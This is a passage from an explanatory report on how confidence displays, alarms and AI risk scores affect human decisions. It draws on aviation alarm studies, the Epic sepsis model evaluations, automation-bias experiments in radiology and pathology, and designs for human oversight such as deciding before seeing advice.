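Price tested confidence displays in a different setting, where people chose a prescription drug plan. The displays included numbers, bars, pie charts, colours and faces, but none of them changed trust or performance compared with no display. Price distinguishes tasks that are hard because people lack information from tasks that are hard because people have too much to process. Comparing many drug plans is the second kind, and a confidence figure only gives people more to process. Price also notes that earlier studies had not compared their displays with showing no confidence information.

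### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

An alarm is a very simple display, but its value depends on more than the quality of its sensors. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the chance that there is a real danger when the alarm sounds:

PPV = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

Suppose an icing alarm detects 90% of dangerous cases but also sounds in 5% of safe ones. The table shows the expected results over 10,000 approaches.

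| Dangerous approaches | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The alarm is equally good in every row, but the last row has so many safe approaches that even a 5% false-alarm rate produces 500 false alarms, compared with nine true ones. Silence is very reassuring, since only one of about 9,500 silent approaches is dangerous.

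Designers often set a low alarm threshold, which produces more false alarms, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, note that well over half the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of possible collisions. *High Marks Overall* (Rosenkrans, 2010) describes a similar concern that too many false alarms in icing forecasts can lead airline pilots to discount later forecasts.

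Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied this cry-wolf effect in a simulated chemical plant. In their first experiment, 56 students did mental arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers for faults. They could respond to an alarm or ignore it, but they couldn't check whether it was true. In every condition, the system detected 80% of faults and raised false alarms for 40% of good containers. The researchers varied only how common faults were, so that the share of alarms that were true (the positive predictive value, or PPV) ranged from 10% to 90%.

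Average response rates rose with the PPV. By the second half of the experiment, people responded to about 16% of alarms when the PPV was 10%, and almost all of them when it was 70% or 90%. This looks like probability matching, in which someone who thinks 30% of alarms are true responds to about 30% of them.

Matching is a poor strategy if the person can't tell true alarms from false ones. With a PPV of 30%, someone who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 30% is right only 58% of the time:

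0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.58

Participants varied widely around the average. Of the 35 whose alarms were correct at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the 16 who responded to some did so as a compromise, because they were reluctant to ignore every alarm. People who ignored the alarms also had more time for their arithmetic.

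Ignoring alarms was sensible in this experiment because both kinds of error were equally bad. In the last row of the icing table, responding is worthwhile if missing real ice is more than about 56 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. In an aircraft it could easily be that bad, so a pilot who ignores an alarm that is usually false may be making a serious mistake.

### Alarms with more than two levels

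A graded or "likelihood" alarm shows how likely a danger is, not only whether the system has detected one. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz. The designer adds a second threshold, so the system shows yellow for a possible danger and red for a probable one. If both colours come from the score that triggers the alarm, the grade reflects what drives the alarm in the same narrow sense that a classifier's top probability reflects what drives its decision.

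Wiczorek and colleagues compared three alarm systems with 44 students in a similar simulated plant. Each system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, and raised 68 alerts. The systems were equally good at detecting faults and differed only in how they labelled the alerts:

- With two levels, every alert was red, and 43% were true.
- With three levels, 88% of the red alerts and 29% of the yellow ones were true.
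- With four levels, 88% of the red alerts, 50% of the amber ones and 18% of the yellow ones were true.

Participants with either graded system made significantly fewer unnecessary repairs than those with two levels. The groups did not differ significantly in missed faults, which are usually more dangerous than unnecessary repairs. The next table shows the estimated total number of wrong decisions, based on the average responses and assuming that people chose at random among alerts of the same colour. The last column shows the fewest errors they could expect to make by using only the colours.

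| System | Alerts acted on | Wrong decisions (estimate) | Fewest expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 38 of 68 red | 35 | 29 |
| Three levels | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 22 | 17 |
| Four levels | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 18 | 17 |

Grading the alerts helped even though participants had no other evidence, because it changed which action was best. With two levels, most alerts were false, so the best policy was to ignore them all, but with three levels the red alerts were clearly worth acting on. The earlier display B couldn't change the best action, because even its low-confidence answers were more often right than wrong.

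The fourth level added nothing for an ideal user, since acting on an amber alert was right exactly half the time. Real participants still made fewer errors with it, mainly because they stopped acting on yellow alerts. Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that participants treated yellow like green, and that a two-level alarm with a better threshold might work just as well. The numbers support this, since an alarm that sounded only for the red and amber cases would sound 34 times, and someone who acted on all 34 would also make about 17 errors. Grading is therefore most useful when the designer can't choose one threshold that suits everyone, for example because the consequences of an unnecessary response vary.

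Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from a third alert level in a more realistic aviation task. In the first of their two experiments, 12 student pilots kept a cursor steady, as a stand-in for flying, while a traffic display warned them of aircraft that might come too close. Adding the third level sped up their responses when the cursor was easy to control but slowed them when it was hard. Sorkin and colleagues had instead found that graded alerts helped people respond better when the other task was difficult.

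The pilots may not have benefited partly because they could already see the traffic on the screen. The middle level marked aircraft that would pass at about the minimum safe distance, and pilots could tell without it that these cases were close, whereas the students in the simulated plant had only the colour to go by.

Wickens and Colcombe also compared two alert thresholds. When the system produced four false alarms for every missed conflict instead of one, pilots responded to its alerts less readily. But their accuracy and control of the cursor improved, probably because they could rely more on the system when it gave no alert. Reducing false alarms can therefore worsen performance if it increases missed dangers.

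### Checking alarms takes time from other work

In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, 80 students could check alarms against the plant's data. A check took about eight seconds and always showed whether the alarm was true. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only one alarm in ten was true, participants checked nearly all of them, and they responded correctly to 98% of alarms.

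People did worse with more reliable alarms. When 70% of alarms were true, only 82% of decisions were correct, because they acted on more alarms without checking. They seemed much more willing to risk an unnecessary repair than to miss a fault, although the experiment penalised both equally. An alarm that is usually right can therefore lead to more errors than one that is usually wrong, if people have time to check the alarms they distrust.

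Checking the alarms took time from participants' other work. Among people whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less, those who could check completed an average of 61 arithmetic tasks, about a fifth fewer than the average of 75 in the first experiment, where people couldn't check. A study that measured only responses to alarms would have missed this difference.

Making each check take about 14 seconds changed little, and only three of 60 new participants ignored more than 80% of their alarms. But adding another task did affect how people responded, so giving users a way to check may not be enough if they are very busy. This is a concern for any product whose designers assume that a person will review each uncertain case.

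### AI in the cockpit and the control tower

Newer research extends this work to more autonomous aircraft. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell added a system that helps pilots direct their attention appropriately. The pilots' performance and trust increased, and their workload fell.

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to ensure that explanations for users such as pilots and air traffic controllers are valid, and to have the system indicate how reliable its output is. The first request roughly concerns whether a display is faithful, and the second whether it predicts correctness. The icing experiments suggest that developers should also have trained users fly with the display in a simulator to test whether it helps when the advice is wrong.

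Miller and colleagues argue that trust in AI on the flight deck should draw on pilots' experience with automation over the past 60 years. Some of that experience also applies outside aviation. For example, a bank that installs an AI fraud alarm can calculate the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are real frauds, using the actual rate of fraud among its transactions rather than a test set in which half the cases are fraudulent. It can also measure how much other work its staff leave undone while checking alerts.

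The benefit McGuirl and Sarter found is harder to transfer. Their aid could be wrong in a few well-understood ways, such as confusing wing ice with tail ice, and instructor pilots know how to respond to both kinds of icing. The pilots also found out within seconds whether a response was working. A chatbot can be wrong about almost anything, and many of its users have no training in the subject they ask about. Feedback is also often slow or missing. For example, a loan officer who refuses an applicant usually doesn't learn whether that person would have repaid.

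## Risk scores and explanations in clinical decision support

Like pilots, hospital staff face rare dangers and frequent false alarms, but they usually wait longer to find out whether an alert was right, and sometimes they never do. If a patient gets antibiotics after an alert and recovers, nobody can be sure that the infection would have become dangerous. The best-known hospital score of this kind predicts sepsis and comes from Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use.

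### What the Epic sepsis score learned to predict

Epic released the first version in 2018. It was a fairly simple formula that weighted information from the patient's record and gave a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 to 20 minutes. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert.

Developers build a sepsis risk score from past patients labelled by whether they had sepsis and when it began. Karandeep Singh, who helped test Epic's score, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic took its cases from billing records and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The displayed number therefore looked like a risk of sepsis but was closer to the chance that clinicians would soon recognise it. The two differ most for patients whose sepsis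 staff overlook, who are also the patients a warning could help most.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis score on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Chance of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 12% |
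| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 5% |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 7% |

The chance of sepsis was 7% overall, 12% with an alert and 5% without one. The absence of an alert was much less reassuring than in the icing example because the score missed two-thirds of the cases. Most of the correct alerts were also of little use because the patients had received antibiotics in time. Only 183 of the 6,971 stays with an alert, less than 3%, were cases of sepsis in which the patient had not.

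Singh and Epic disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Singh thought billing codes were too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients, but he did not think Epic had made a mistake in its own analysis.

### Was the score following clinicians' suspicions?

If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, and the order raises the patient's risk score, the score will look accurate without having given the doctor any new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for this effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which doctors use to check for sepsis, as signs of treatment. They calculated the score's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

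| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the score did no better than chance. About 5% of alerts were right, the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis. This affected most cases, because clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria in 85% of stays with sepsis.

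The sepsis score's inputs included antibiotics, so it may have relied on what clinicians had already done. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the team suspected some of the data encoded clinicians' own suspicions of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

But early predictions are also harder because the record contains less information. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. When they excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a drop of 0.15 for Epic's score. Much of the decline therefore happened without access to orders, and only the remaining 0.06 is evidence that Epic's score relies on them. That part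 could be somewhat larger, since nursing scores may reflect a nurse's worry about a patient.

Changing a patient's record, for example by deleting the antibiotic order, and recalculating the score would be a more direct test. Kamran and colleagues instead compared scores from different times. Their results are strong evidence that, at this hospital, the score added nothing before clinicians acted, but weaker evidence of why.

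A faithful list of factors might have helped here. If "antibiotics ordered" had appeared at the top, the doctor who ordered them would have seen that the score partly reflected their own decision.

### The second version

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients.

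In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model beforehand. To compare the health systems, they set each one's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
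| AUROC before patients met the criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Alert threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began before a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version clearly outperformed the first, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The second version also lost little accuracy when the researchers excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted, so its scores can't simply have reflected clinicians' actions.

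The same score means different things at different hospitals. With these thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. A nurse who moves between hospitals would have to relearn what counts as a high score.

These AUROC figures also overstate how useful the score is at any given moment. Many studies judge a score by each patient's highest value during a stay, as *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out, but a nurse sees one value at a time. When Wong, Currey and colleagues judged every score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. To catch one case that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts. Muting repeated alerts for the same patient reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining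 ones more accurate.

Identifying sepsis from records causes a further problem. In this study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, so patients with untreated sepsis counted as not having it. The alerts were also live during the study, so an alert could have prompted the orders that later made it count as correct. Sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels, which suggests this effect was small.

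In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found that the performance of another, locally trained model also varied substantially between three definitions and was highest for Sepsis-3. But Sepsis-3 may set the start of the illness too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases, and on average they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patients met the definition. A model can therefore correctly predict when a patient will meet the definition and still give its warning after a good doctor would have started treatment.

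The journalist Anuja Vaidya reports that Epic has responded to critical reviews by saying that most of the studies tested its first-generation models. This is a fair objection if the studies are used to judge the current product. But in August 2025, according to Epic's own figures, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first sepsis model, and 95 used the second.

### Does showing the sepsis score help patients?

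There is some evidence that even the first version helped. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients whom the algorithm flagged got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the warning. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic said the antibiotics came almost an hour sooner. Because the trial was randomised, differences between the patients are unlikely to explain the result.

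This seems to conflict with Michigan's finding that the score was useless before clinicians acted, but the settings differed, and the MetroHealth warning went to pharmacists as well as emergency staff. A warning that repeats what a doctor already suspects could still speed up treatment if it gets a pharmacist to prepare the antibiotics. Other hospitals may not see the same benefit. Kamran and colleagues cite an earlier study in which using the score did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

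### Wrong suggestions and the reader's experience

Experiments on medical images show more directly what happens when a display is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an influential 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers had made up the suggestions but presented them as the output of a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

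*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar test with brain scans. Nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion → wrong suggestion | Scans with a false AI finding rated unremarkable, without AI → with AI |
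|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but much less in the mammogram study. That study compared cases with right and wrong AI suggestions rather than reading with and without AI, so some of its gap may come from harder images. The scan results for each level of experience come from only 30 readings.

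In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each description included an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage, followed by a short interpretation. For each case, half the trainees saw a reasonable percentage and the other half saw one that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

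Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a reasonable figure and 45.3% with a wrong one. For cancers, the rate fell from 92% to 48%. Trainees in their fourth and fifth years were hardly affected, at 90.7% and 89.3%. The less experienced group seemed to notice that something was wrong, since they rated their confidence in the wrong figures at 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the reasonable ones, but their doubts were apparently too weak to make them reject the advice. The study used no real images or patients, and it lacked a group that saw no figure, so it can't show how much of the difference came from good figures helping.

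### A 7% rate of automation bias among pathologists

Most of these experiments used invented advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working AI system with real errors. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first did this alone, then again two weeks later with the AI's estimate, its markings of individual cells and an explanation based on example images. In half the cases they had ten seconds to look.

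The AI reduced the average error in the experts' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with time pressure.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI changed a practical decision. A common type of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead to a misleading result. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI, the expert's estimate crossed the threshold to agree with the AI's. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38. The study counts those 38 cases, 7% of the assessments made with AI, as automation bias.

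More of these changes did harm than good, even though the estimates became more accurate on average. If the threshold for a decision lies between 23% and 27%, correcting an estimate from 70% to 60% doesn't affect the decision, but a small shift from 27% to 23% can reverse it.

The 7% figure is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so the share of experts who gave in when they were right and the AI was wrong must be higher. But people who estimate the same image twice will sometimes change from a right estimate to a wrong one by chance. A second round without AI would have shown how many of the 38 changes would have happened anyway.

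Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent (there were 19 in each half), but it raised their average size from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. Rosbach and colleagues estimated that the experts gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 with it, compared with 0.57 and 0.50 for their own earlier estimate. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The study can't show whether the explanations helped, because every participant saw them.

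Counting changed decisions can also miss an effect on confidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes became more or less sure of their reading without changing it. They most often said this was because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. The paper calls this possible "passive reassurance" because nothing they had seen in the image accounted for the change.

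### Probabilities, confidence and heat maps

The form of a display can matter as much as its accuracy. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl and colleagues had 302 people, mostly doctors, diagnose skin lesions from photographs with different kinds of AI support. One display showed the probability of each of seven diagnoses, another showed only the probability that the lesion was malignant, and a third showed similar images with known diagnoses.

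Tschandl and colleagues found that only the full list of probabilities improved diagnosis, raising accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Participants had to choose among seven diagnoses, and a single probability of malignancy only partly narrowed the choice. The similar images contained more relevant information, but participants had to compare them and draw their own conclusions. Deliberately misleading probabilities made even experts less accurate.

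Confidence scores have good and bad effects on clinicians, as they do on other people. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian and Asan (2025) tested 28 health professionals on breast cancer decisions. High confidence scores increased trust but led to over-reliance and less accurate diagnoses. When scores were low, clinicians agreed with the system less and took longer. Some explanations also increased stress.

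In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model, while others saw predictions from models with a built-in bias, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

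| Support | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease, which could have given clinicians a reason to ignore the prediction. But the maps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, and that difference was not statistically significant. Unlike the harmless-looking factor lists that Slack and colleagues produced, these maps showed the fault. Even a display that reveals what is wrong with a model may therefore fail to protect its users, because they still have to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant, conclude that the prediction is unreliable, and diagnose the patient without it.

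### A wrong label that physicians didn't unlearn

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors discover a bad display through experience, in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. In the first, 105 physicians decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 fictitious patients, and saw immediately after each decision whether the patient recovered. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

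Participants gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

The physicians' own choices help explain why they didn't find the error. With 30 patients in each group, the expected numbers were roughly as follows:

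| Label | Treated | Untreated | Expected recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 27 | 3 | 19 |
| Less sensitive | 17 | 13 | 14 |

The "highly sensitive" label led physicians to give the drug to more patients in that group. More of those patients recovered only because more of them got the drug, but this made the label seem correct. The physicians saw just three untreated patients in the group, too few to show how many would have recovered without treatment. They had much better evidence about the other group, and their rating for it was about right.

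In the second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, but the physicians still didn't realise this. Real doctors would have more information than a label and an outcome, such as test results and a patient's history. But they would also wait longer for the outcome, and few would see 60 similar patients in a row. A hospital can avoid the problem by comparing outcomes among patients who received the same treatment, which individual doctors can rarely do reliably from memory.

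### What the Swedish mammography trial tested

The strongest evidence that a risk score can improve care comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, and false alarms did not increase.

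In one trial, AI software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, so the second readings went to the women most likely to have cancer. The radiologists could also see the score, and for examinations scored 8 to 10 the software marked suspicious areas on the image. In the interim results, the number of readings fell by 44%.

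The trial compared this whole arrangement with ordinary screening, so it can't show whether the radiologists judged the images better because they saw the score or because the marks drew their attention to something they would have missed. The choice of who reads each image could help even if the radiologists ignored the score. A clinic that bought the same software but used it only to display the score would be using something the trial didn't test.

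The higher detection rate doesn't prove that more women benefited either, because screening also finds some slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. The rate of cancers that appear between screenings is a better measure, since these are often cancers that screening missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a display, presented at a radiology conference in late 2026, that is meant to show radiologists when to disregard the AI. The system sorts mammograms into three zones: reliable positive predictions, reliable negative predictions, and uncertain cases. For uncertain cases, it suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment. This is a sensible use of a confidence score because radiologists have the image in front of them.

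| | Standard reading without AI | Standard AI | AI with three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative readings that were right | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

These are conference results, and the article's summary gives 93% instead of 95% for cancers found. A third of the mammograms that readers cleared without AI were cancer cases, so the test must have included far more cancers than ordinary screening does. The three methods did not differ significantly in specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) or in overall AUROC. Given the large rise in cancers found, the study may have been too small to detect a change in false alarms. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said larger studies with readers were needed.

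### The case for scores that nobody explains

The Swedish trial supports an argument for using some scores without explaining them. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands if trials have shown they work, and they could treat risk scores the same way. A trial also shows how clinicians respond to the score, which an explanation of the model can't. Adding explanations could even do harm. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations may produce misplaced confidence, which is particularly dangerous in medicine.

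This is a good argument only for scores that have passed such a trial, and most have not. Hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's first sepsis score when outside researchers showed that it worked poorly at Michigan.

The comparison with drugs also has limits, because a pill contains the same chemical in every hospital, while a score depends on local patients, equipment and habits. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first Epic score did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, cancer patients and patients with several illnesses. A new scanner or a change in when nurses take blood could also affect a score, so one successful trial can't guarantee that the score will keep working.

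Clinicians can also use information about how a score was built, even without an explanation of each result. Anyone who knew that the first version of Epic's sepsis score used antibiotics as an input, and dated sepsis from the clinician's intervention, could have predicted its main weakness without seeing any patient's score. It also helps to know which findings a score includes. A doctor who finds cold, blotchy skin should raise the estimated risk if the score takes no account of the physical examination, but doing so when the score already includes that finding would count the same evidence twice.

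Explanations of individual results are most likely to help when a clinician already disagrees with the system. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians thought aloud as they considered AI treatment recommendations. One was surprised that a recommendation depended on a change in blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. The researchers thought explanations may have prompted clinicians to consider more factors, especially when a recommendation contradicted their judgment. A doctor could then check whether the kidney result was recent and correct. That check is worth the time only if the result influenced the recommendation, which the hospital or developer can determine with an intervention test.

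## Designs and legal duties meant to make oversight work

Heat maps that exposed a model's bias did little to protect the clinicians who saw them from being misled by it. Some designers therefore try to give users information or controls they can act on. A route drawn on a maze lets people check advice with little effort, and a button for excluding a source lets them rerun an agent without it. Other designs control when the advice appears, or tell users how well the system has done on similar cases. Lawmakers have set rules for displays, though most of these concern whether people can understand a display rather than whether it accurately reflects what drove the system's decision.

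### Deciding before seeing the advice

Someone who sees the advice first may never work out their own answer to compare it with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested remedies for this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose ingredients to replace, with help from a simulated AI system. In one design they had to answer before they saw the advice, and could then change their answer. In another they saw the advice only if they asked for it, and in a third they had to wait for it.

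These designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the advice and an explanation. The main result combines all three designs, so it is weaker evidence for deciding first on its own. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chooses features by customer satisfaction would probably drop them. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy mental effort, who may need these designs least.

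Deciding first can't give people knowledge they lack. The volunteers who guessed incomes in an earlier experiment also answered before seeing the model's prediction, and confidence figures didn't make them significantly more accurate. Deciding first also takes as long as doing the task without AI, which defeats the purpose of many products. A bank could limit the extra time by requiring loan officers to decide first on only a random tenth of files. That would also show how often officers disagree with the model before seeing its recommendation.

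### Showing how the system did on similar cases

An overall accuracy figure, like display A in the earlier example, can't help anyone find the errors, but a local figure such as "right on 60% of cases like this one" can. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of figure in a study of 272 US adults, who judged from census records whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year.

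To get the local figures, the researchers trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of simple questions, to predict the main model's errors. They treated people in the same branch as similar, and the display showed the share of that group the main model had judged correctly. Like the audit models described earlier, the tree does not show what caused the decision. It also distinguished the main model's right predictions from its wrong ones only 66% of the time.

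Participants practised on ten cases and then judged 40 for a bonus, learning after each one whether they had been right. The AI system was right on 32 of the 40.

| What participants saw | Average correct decisions out of 40 |
|---|---|
| No AI | 31.2 |
| Prediction only | 31.6 |
| Prediction, after being told that the AI is right 80% of the time | 31.8 |
| Prediction and its confidence | 33.0 |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 32.6 |

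Behzad and colleagues write that any level of information about the AI's performance improved results. Their own figures don't support this, because the group that knew only the AI's overall accuracy did not do significantly better than people without AI. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a medical article by some of the same researchers, almost certainly reports the same study, since it also describes 272 participants and five conditions. The article concludes that stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions at all. This conclusion fits the data better, although the study was too small to rule out a slight benefit.

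Both papers probably overstate the benefit of the other figures. The significant gains are relative to people who had no AI, a group the researchers recruited separately rather than assigned at random. The fairer comparison is with people who saw only the prediction. Relative to them, showing confidence added 1.4 correct decisions out of 40, and showing local accuracy added 1.0. Based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the first gain is borderline statistically significant and the second could easily be chance.

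The effect on reliance was clearer. The next table shows how the odds of following the AI changed, compared with people who saw only its prediction.

| Case | With confidence | With accuracy on similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | × 2.1 | × 2.2 |
| AI wrong, figure below 80% | × 0.61 | × 0.55 |
| AI wrong, figure above 80% | × 2.8 | × 1.9 |

When the AI was wrong, both figures helped if they were low and did harm if they were high. The medical article calls the local figure especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In those cases, however, people who saw the local figure followed the AI more often than people who saw no figure. They followed the AI less often than people who saw the confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant.

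The main advantage of a local figure might be that a poor record on similar cases could warn users when the model is wrongly confident. The experiment couldn't show this because Behzad and colleagues chose only cases in which the local figure and the confidence score were on the same side of 80%, so the two never conflicted.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* makes recommendations for physicians based on a study of online volunteers guessing incomes, which is a large leap. Physicians have training and can order another test, so a warning might help them more than it helped the volunteers. But a hospital may have too few similar patients to measure the model's accuracy precisely. If the model was right on 33 of 40 similar patients, the display would show 82.5%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The hospital should also count only patients who were not in the training data, since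 the income model was right on 90% of the people it had trained on but 80% of new ones.

### Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer

A system can also decide which outputs a person must check before anyone uses them. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, built such a system for medication instructions that a language model rewrites in plain language for patients. Software scores each text for readability and for whether it keeps the meaning and facts of the original. If a score falls below a threshold, or the dose or timing contradicts the medication record, a reviewer has to approve or correct the text. Supervisors watch how often texts need review and adjust the thresholds.

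A reviewer who learns that the text lists two tablets and the record lists one can resolve the discrepancy in seconds, whereas a general label such as "medium risk" doesn't show them what to check. However, an error that no check detects reaches the patient without review, and reviewers may come to assume that anything without a flag is safe. Jerry and colleagues haven't yet tested the system with users, so nobody knows how many errors it catches.

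### What an audit of a display would contain

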